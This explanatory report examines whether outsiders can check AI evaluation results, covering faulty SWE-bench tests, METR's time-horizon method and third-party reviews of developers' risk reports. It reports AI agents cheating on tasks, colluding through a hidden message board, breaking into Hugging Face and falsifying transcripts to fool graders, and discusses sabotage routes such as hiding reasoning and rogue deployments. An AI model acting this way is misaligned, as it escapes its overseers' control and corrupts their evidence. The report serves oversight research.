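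Companies can test each other's models. Anthropic ran its auditing agent on OpenAI's models as well as its own, and found concerning behaviour in all of them, though nothing it considered egregious. This gave a second opinion on OpenAI's models but did not test OpenAI's graders, because Anthropic did not compare the graders' scores with human labels on the same transcripts.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

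Some graders are ordinary programs, which at least do not share an AI model's patterns of reasoning. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests AI systems on 500 real programming problems from public Python projects. The AI system receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a fix. A program then runs hidden tests, and the fix must pass them all.

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, with three assigned to each. It became a standard measure of progress, and OpenAI tracks such coding abilities as part of its framework for managing severe risks. In February 2026 the company withdrew its support in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each,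 and found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4 percent.

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation". The description never mentioned that name, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail.

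The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, which it selected from those its model often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. Problems that a model keeps failing are a good place to look for tests that reject correct answers, but tests that accept wrong answers would mostly be among the 362 problems that the audit left out.

The faulty tests also helped to expose memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one included details from a later version of the software. OpenAI then found that models from three companies could reproduce parts of the problems or their official solutions, presumably because these were in their training data.

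OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and retracted the recommendation. This time OpenAI used both AI agents and people. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 to be broken, while engineers working in parallel found 249. The two groups differed most on tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1 percent.

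By then, the best models had passed 80.3 percent of the tasks. If 30 percent of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 70 percent, so the best models must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those may have had tests that were too easy, and the models may have guessed or remembered what the others required.

An outsider could do much of this work because the tasks and tests were public. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports one person's audit of the whole set, which classed 15 to 24 percent of the tasks as unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's figure but excludes tests that were too lenient. The auditor reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

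### When a grader is withdrawn

Anyone can keep a copy of a test program, but many AI graders run only on their owner's computers, so once the owner retires one, outsiders cannot run it again, even if they have every transcript and the exact instructions. Reuel and colleagues' reporting format has a field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, but it was blank in every record they collected.

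Changing the grader can make an AI system's behaviour seem to change when it hasn't. In the earlier example, an AI system misbehaved 1.28 percent of the time and the grader flagged 3 percent of its transcripts. A new grader with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent would flag 2.1 percent of the same transcripts. A reader who saw only the two published rates might conclude that the system had become safer.

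Fiedler cites advice to run a new grader on the same hand-labelled data as the old one, which gives error rates for both. This works only if the developer kept the labels and transcripts. If only the old scores survive, nobody can tell how the new grader would have scored the same behaviour. Developers could avoid part of the problem by using a grader with public parameters, which outsiders could save.

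Results can also change while the grader is still available. After OpenAI published the original analysis, Apollo Research used better prompts and statistics to revise its figures on how often GPT-5 noticed it was being tested. An outsider could not reproduce the original figures without a saved copy of the earlier prompts.

### What outsiders can rebuild

How much an outsider can do depends on which part of the result is in question.

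| Part of the result | What an outsider needs | Is the developer's help necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring instructions and threshold | The published text | Only if they are unpublished |
| The grader | The same version of the AI model or program | Not if it is public or still on sale |
| New transcripts | The tested model, the scenarios and the harness | Often, because scenarios and pre-release versions may be private |
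| The grader's error rates in the original test | A random sample of the original transcripts, with their scores | Yes |
| The reported rate | The score for every transcript | Yes |

An outsider with access to a released AI model and a published description of the test can write new scenarios, build a similar grader for comparison and measure its errors by hand. If this grader flags misbehaviour in 1 percent of transcripts and the developer reported 3 percent, the difference could come from the scenarios, the harness, the version of the AI model or either grader. The outsider would need the original transcripts to find out how much of the difference came from the developer's grader.

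Developers have some good reasons not to publish their transcripts. The transcripts may contain dangerous instructions, and published tests can end up in the training data of later models, as happened with SWE-bench. But reviewers can check confidential material without publishing it. Krewski's team did this with the medical records behind the air-pollution studies, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has reviewed some developers' unpublished safety material.

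Such reviewers should draw the sample themselves, since a developer that chose the transcripts might leave out the hardest ones to grade. If two people each labeled all 3,000 transcripts at five minutes per transcript, they would need about 500 hours in total. One American utility expected to spend three times as long on the design summary for a single system in a nuclear plant. Records of AI agents working for hours would take much longer to read, so reviewers might have to accept a smaller sample and a wider range of possible rates.

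## Can outsiders recompute the capability figures that AI developers and evaluators publish?

An outsider needs the grader's mark for every test attempt behind a capability figure to recompute it. The non-profit METR publishes these marks, along with its code, for its best-known measure, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists each AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task that the system completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. In a post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) corrected the misreading that the time horizon is how long a system can work unattended.

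### From passes and failures to hours

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's data as 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. METR typically had about four engineers attempt each task and took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For 29 percent of the tasks, it could not get a valid time this way and used an expert's figure. Each AI system attempted each task, usually eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or failure.

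METR fits a curve to each system's results:

probability of success = logistic(*b* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the system's time horizon, and the logistic function is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*). When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the term in brackets is zero and the probability of success is 50 percent. The slope *b* sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer.

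Anyone can work out the slope from two published horizons. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50 percent success and 27 minutes at 80 percent. The logistic function reaches 0.8 when *x* is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.386, so:

*b* = 1.386 ÷ (log₂ 289 − log₂ 27) = 1.386 ÷ (8.17 − 4.75) ≈ 0.4

With that slope, the curve predicts these success rates:

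| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 289 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The slope is shallow, with each doubling of task length cutting the odds of success by only about a third, so a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.5 had completed 55 percent of 289-minute tasks instead of 50 percent, its horizon would have been about 40 percent longer.

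Someone rebuilding the curve from a written description can get it wrong by using the wrong logarithm base. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a version of the formula that uses natural logarithms, in which the same curve has a slope of about 0.58 rather than 0.4. Using 0.4 in that version would give Opus 4.5 an 80 percent horizon of 9 minutes instead of 27.

### What changed when people refitted the data

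METR found one mistake itself. Until March 2026, its program penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest systems, most tasks lie on the upper part of the curve, so a shallower curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent systems by up to 20 percent and changed those of older systems less.

The same note tried other defensible choices on Claude Opus 4.6, then the top system, and nearly all of them lowered its horizon.

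| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (corrected model) | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Use only the tasks METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | About 10–15% lower |
| Correct for noise in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

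The 9-hour result is odd because a better performance led to a lower score. Opus 4.6 had failed a few very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit such failures only by becoming shallower. Without them, the curve fell more steeply and reached 50 percent at a shorter task length. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

The private-task result comes mainly from a few public research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. An outsider can repeat the calculation with and without them, but cannot check Anthropic's statement or re-run the roughly 85 percent of the suite that METR keeps private.

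All these results fall within the uncertainty METR already published. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Most of the interval's width comes from the choice of tasks, and refitting the same tasks cannot reduce that part.

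Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, questioned the shape of the curve. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI system rises with the time it takes a human, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their curve predicted held-out results better than the standard one on all twelve measures they used. For some older systems, it gave horizons outside METR's 95 percent intervals.

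They also found that repeated attempts at the same task add less information than independent attempts would. A system either passed every attempt or failed every attempt on 83 percent of the tasks it tried, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if attempts were independent.

### The human times

The human completion times are the weakest part of the data. METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January 2026 revision of the task suite. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. He also says the tasks are unrealistic, which METR itself has said.

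In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human completion times could affect the time horizons. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for failed ones raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

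If METR's engineers had all taken twice as long as they should have, every time horizon would be twice as long, but the ratio between this year's and last year's would stay the same. The error could distort the trend only if it varied with task length, for instance because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best engineers. ErnestScribbler could not test for that with the published data and asked METR for more.

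Some evidence suggests that the source of the human times could matter. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated time horizons for AI systems answering without written reasoning, using human times that were partly measured and partly estimated. Restricting the analysis to measured times made the doubling time longer, although the uncertainty was large. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a different AI benchmark and found that a single curve fitted well from June 2023 to February 2026. AI models estimated all the human times in that study, so it offers some support for a steady trend but very little for any particular horizon in hours.

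### Doubling times

METR's January revision reports three doubling times, one for each starting point of the trend. The UK AI Security Institute refitted METR's data using the 80 percent horizon for *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) and got a doubling time of 4.2 months. Even small differences in doubling time matter when someone projects the trend forward by a year.

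| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 50% horizon since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, 50% horizon since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, 50% horizon since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| UK AI Security Institute, 80% horizon | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

*How to game the METR plot* suggests that the steady trend may be almost built into the method. As evidence, it tries to derive the horizons from each system's overall accuracy, without using results on individual tasks. This criticism is partly right. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's horizons are almost identical to a rescaled score of general ability on the suite, so converting that score into hours adds less than it appears to. But the fit does not use release dates, so the curve cannot by itself make newer systems score better than older ones.

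Refitting can't settle a dispute over what counts as a success. In June 2026 METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of the tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was counted. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. To choose between the figures, a reviewer would have to read the transcripts and regrade the attempts, deciding which involved cheating.

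METR has since tried to extend the measure in an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. Longer tasks solve the problem of systems outgrowing the test, but they make the human completion times harder to check, since few people will spend weeks on a task so that METR can time them.

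### One model, two harnesses

The harness around an AI model can change its score more than any of these statistical choices. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of small games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026 its organiser, the ARC Prize Foundation, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

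Both scores are correct. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the score for comparing different companies' models, while 99.9 percent shows what Astra can do with good supporting software. The higher score is usually the relevant one for a safety decision, because even if a dangerous ability appears only with the right supporting software, anyone who builds that software can use it.

An outsider with the games and the model but a different harness could get either result, or one in between. This is the same problem as a missing parameter file in an epidemic model, except that the missing piece may be a service that runs only on the developer's computers.

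### Figures that need the developer's records

Some capability figures describe work inside an AI company, and only that company has the data behind them. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research that its Claude models lead. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that this share had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Also in September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

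| Claim | What an outsider would need | The developer's own caveats |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | A list of all the research work in both months; the definition of "leads"; the weight given to large and small jobs; the rating model and its instructions; a random sample of rated work | Anthropic's own models made the ratings; people supervised the work that Claude led |
| OpenAI's research intern | Every task that staff gave to agents, including abandoned ones; the human time for each and who estimated it; the rule for success; a log of human interventions | People still set the research priorities; the mix of tasks may have changed |

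How the jobs are weighted could matter a great deal. If a laboratory has 100 jobs, and Claude leads 26 that take a person one hour each while the other 74 take ten hours each, then Claude leads 26 percent of the jobs but only about 3 percent of the hours.

Mistakes by the rating model probably explain little of the index's rise from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. If the model often credited Claude with work that people had led, it should have done so in February too, yet its rate of false credit that month must have been below about 1 percent. This argument fails if Anthropic changed the rating model between the two months, or if newer work is harder to rate. Comparing the ratings with hand labels for a few hundred jobs from each month would settle the question.

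OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) summarises the company's November update. Agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of 4-to-8-hour tasks, up from 13 percent. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the successful longer tasks still needed a person to step in.

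OpenAI's caveat about the mix of tasks matters because a change in the mix can raise the overall success rate by itself. Its agents succeeded on 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run and on 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running models. If monitoring made up a fifth of a hypothetical workload of these two jobs, the overall success rate would be 36 percent. If it made up three-fifths, the rate would be 57 percent, even if the agents had not improved. That increase is nearly as large as the one OpenAI reported for 2-to-4-hour tasks. Success rates for each kind of task in both months would show how much of the reported rise came from better agents.

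The published detail has at least let an outsider challenge estimates extrapolated from METR's time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used company data to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time. His estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The estimates extrapolated from METR's horizons were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

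Part of that gap comes from how METR defines human time. It measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Dividing the gap by ten still leaves a factor of 3 or 4, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain. Naam could not repeat this analysis for Anthropic, which has not released comparable data.

METR had access inside Anthropic and recomputed a related figure there. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic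 had not yet released, which nobody working from public models could have found out.

METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot weigh all of METR's reasons. Readers can instead work from what the company publishes. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used one published figure as the starting point for his own estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, and noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

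### Measuring the outcome itself

Instead of recomputing a developer's figure, a reviewer can sometimes measure the outcome it is meant to predict. Developers usually use an AI model's answers to written questions to infer whether it would help a beginner with dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

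In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the group without it. This result counts against the assumption that a high score on a biology test means a large benefit in the lab.

The result is weaker evidence that AI gives no help. With so few successes, the true difference could be anywhere from about 9 percentage points against AI to 6 points in its favour, and 6 points would nearly double the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group.

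The trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Such trials take months to run and report, so their results will usually apply to models that developers have already replaced. Still, the trial needed no access to anyone's test questions, graders or logs, so a developer's mistake in any of those could not have affected it.

### Rebuilding AI results from papers

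Capability figures rest on methods that researchers describe in papers, so it matters whether a paper alone is enough to reproduce a result. Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without using their authors' code, and succeeded with 63.5 percent (*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, 2019). For 50 of the papers, he sent the authors questions. He reproduced about 85 percent of the papers whose authors replied, but only 4 percent of those whose authors did not. Authors who reply may also write clearer papers, but a gap this large suggests that many papers leave out something only their authors know.

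OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch, writing all the code and running the experiments. The papers' authors helped divide the work into 8,316 small requirements, which an AI grader marks. The best agent in the original study, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0 percent. On three of the papers, doctoral researchers scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours, and OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6 percent.

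Later scores are much higher but harder to compare. In December 2025, DeepCode's developers reported that their system, which turns papers into programs, scored about 74 percent on a lighter version of PaperBench. That version grades the code without running it, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can reproduce a paper's numbers, as checking a capability figure requires.

More recent tests suggest that agents are still unreliable at the work a reviewer would most like to hand over. In OpenAI's November data, agents succeeded on 29 percent of jobs that involved building environments to train or test models. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met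 the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Agents do better when a person has already chosen the question and the data are public. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of the time horizons met both conditions, and AI wrote almost all of its code.

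## What have outside reviewers been able to check inside AI companies?

Some AI developers now publish risk reports, in which they use test scores and capability figures to argue that a model is safe enough to use. METR has reviewed several of these reports with access to internal documents, staff and unreleased models.

### How a risk report is built

A risk report gives evidence for a set of claims and draws a conclusion from them about the chance of a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first, written as practice for duties that its safety policy might later impose. It concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own, against their developer's intentions, in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible.

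The report considered nine routes to such an outcome, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or hiding flaws in code. It also made three general claims about Claude Opus 4: the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

Sabotage would require ability, concealment and a motive, like the inputs to an AND gate in a fault tree. The claims that a model lacks each of these are not independent. If the model can hide its goals, tests for dangerous goals provide little evidence that it has no motive, so the claims about concealment and motive could fail together.

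A fault tree also produces a number that another analyst can recalculate, unlike a verbal rating such as "very low". METR complained that a later Anthropic report did not specify how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would point to dangerous goals. Without such a threshold, two reviewers could accept the same evidence and still give different ratings.

### The first review

METR began its official review in August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft of its sabotage risk report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also shared an internal review of the report, samples of data from its tests for bad behaviour, and its evidence that the model fell short of one of the company's capability thresholds.

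METR then gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. For example, METR asked whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability, and whether anyone had seen the model deliberately do badly in tests. Anthropic answered every item but did not let METR publish the answers.

METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, so that it could compare their accounts with the company's. Anthropic appealed for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. One interview is a weak test. If a fifth of knowledgeable employees would have contradicted the company, interviewing one of them at random would have had an 80 percent chance of missing the problem, and interviewing ten would have had about an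 11 percent chance.

The checklist did lead to one important correction. If training penalises a model for writing about misbehaviour in the reasoning that developers monitor, the model may stop writing about it without behaving any better. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

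METR found this error by asking a question, which Anthropic then investigated. METR often could not check what Anthropic's staff had not rechecked themselves. For example, it could not verify the company's estimates of the increase in effective compute from earlier models to Opus 4, although those estimates helped to rule out a sudden jump in ability. METR also considered testing Anthropic's monitoring on METR's own collection of transcripts of models misbehaving, but decided that the behaviours were too different from those Anthropic was looking for.

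METR's review still improved the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9. METR agreed that the risk was very low but doubted that Anthropic could rule out as much as it claimed. A model might learn to recognise a test, or to avoid revealing a motive, without ever reasoning about it in writing.

### What the public report on Opus 4.6 left out

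In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR its report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and METR asked more than two dozen questions about it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting arguments weak.

METR questioned the tests for dangerous goals because it expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of the invented scenarios as artificial. Good behaviour in them would then be weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. An older Claude model had also graded some of the scenarios that tempted Opus 4.6 to misbehave. Models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes, so METR recommended using several different AI models for important reviews and having people check their judgments.

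METR found a further reason for doubt in its own data. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor. The comparison was rough because METR had used different software and cheating-detection methods for the two models. METR thought the cheating was somewhat at odds with the claim that training had largely given the model an honest character, although cheating on a programming task is very different from planning a catastrophe.

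Two other problems came to light only in private correspondence. One involved an automated scan that Anthropic had used to look for training environments (simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward) that might reward seeking power. Anthropic told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4 percent of the environments. The failures might not have been random, since whatever made an environment hard to scan could also make it unusual in other ways. Anthropic's staff did a basic check of the unscanned environments and found them no more worrying than the rest. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

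The other problem was in experiments testing how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic reported that it was much better at this than earlier models, then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. The correction helped Anthropic's case because it made the model look less dangerous. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in the other experiments.

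METR reviewed the 11 February version of the report, then reviewed it again after Anthropic revised it in response. The revisions resolved two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) advises readers to use the February review because it assesses the report as Anthropic originally wrote it. Readers can then see how many problems an outsider found before the two sides began to agree.

Anthropic could redact METR's review or veto its publication. It asked for few edits, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed. METR was free throughout to say publicly that it was doing the review, so people would have noticed if the review had never been published, but they would not have known why.

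### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to be dangerous. Most of its tests of autonomous ability had become too easy for newer models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey more closely after Anthropic shared the questions and a summary of its follow-up conversations.

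| Answer | At first | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely (less than a 50% chance) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, and it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

The follow-up was lopsided, because Anthropic questioned only the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. It said they had been answering a different question or had changed their minds on reflection. Some of the other 11 might have misread the question too. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to rule a capability threshold in or out, and in one table it asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

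The survey could not have supported the conclusion, however well it was run or however many employees answered, because the lowest answer available was "less than a 50% chance". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, they would all have ticked that box. METR suggested adding an option for "less than a 1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

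That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it would not have existed before the release. A reviewer advising on a new model, or on one that a company uses only internally, cannot rely on evidence from public use. In those cases, weaknesses in the company's own evidence matter much more.

Anthropic's next report, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the report set out its model of misalignment risk more formally than it treated its other two subjects, automated research and chemical or biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". METR's March conclusions were about an earlier report, so the change does not show that they were wrong.

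### Four companies at once

By then METR had taken a different approach and written the risk assessment itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full written reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI.

METR examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months.

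METR collected much of the evidence itself. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), it used four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended tasks to measure what agents could do. It also ran experiments on how misleading a model's written reasoning can be. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI to test whether the company's monitoring would catch it.

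METR relied on the companies for other facts. They described their monitoring, reported some incidents privately, and said they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. Statements like the last one deserve some caution, because Anthropic had given METR a mistaken, though apparently honest, answer about training pressure on reasoning the year before.

The companies had less control over publication than in the earlier reviews. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its private information METR could use. None had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after they commented.

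But any company could leave the exercise without an announcement at any time before it approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore can't tell from the published report whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If companies with worse findings are more likely to leave, those that remain will look better than the industry as a whole.

METR acknowledged other limits. Companies could remove or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it resisted. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented that METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation.

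### Reconstructing an attack from logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they left each other messages through a system for installing software and worked together on ways to cheat.

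OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' shared message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

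METR worked out from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. It also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked, rather than to steal its answers. They had already found a way to calculate the answers, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them if they had not used the intended method. METR understood from OpenAI that no such check existed.

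The agents expected someone to read their transcripts, so some of them worked out how to make a transcript show one command when they had run another. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, but the true figure may be higher because it could count only the ones it recognised. The message board helped because it was a second record of the same events.

The investigators also misread some of the evidence at first. They took the word "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, to be a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. Although they had all the messages, they needed help to understand them, much as Axtell and Axelrod had to meet to settle ambiguities in a written description.

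The three reviewers had far too much material to read themselves, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, and they described those agents as often unreliable. Some findings also rest on small samples. To trace the influence of the main organising agent, for example, METR examined 30 randomly chosen transcripts and found 9 in which the agent had received assignments that originated with the organising agent. The true share could be from about 15 to 50 percent.

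OpenAI controlled the scope of METR's investigation and chose the dates. METR did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The first visit lasted two days. In its first draft, METR questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, and in its second, it noted that the data were incomplete. After each draft, OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI could redact private information, and it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had used more than 100.

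A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* thought OpenAI had taken credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. OpenAI's willingness to provide more data counts in its favour, but METR got that data because OpenAI agreed, and another company could refuse.

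METR had outlined a broader investigation a month earlier. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the investigation would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. METR thought this could take weeks or months.

### Which of these checks was a re-derivation?

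METR's projects differ in how much of the evidence it produced or analysed for itself.

| Project | Method | METR's own contribution | What came from the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the 2025 report | Review of an argument | One interview; earlier time-horizon tests | The report, test samples, checklist answers and computing estimates |
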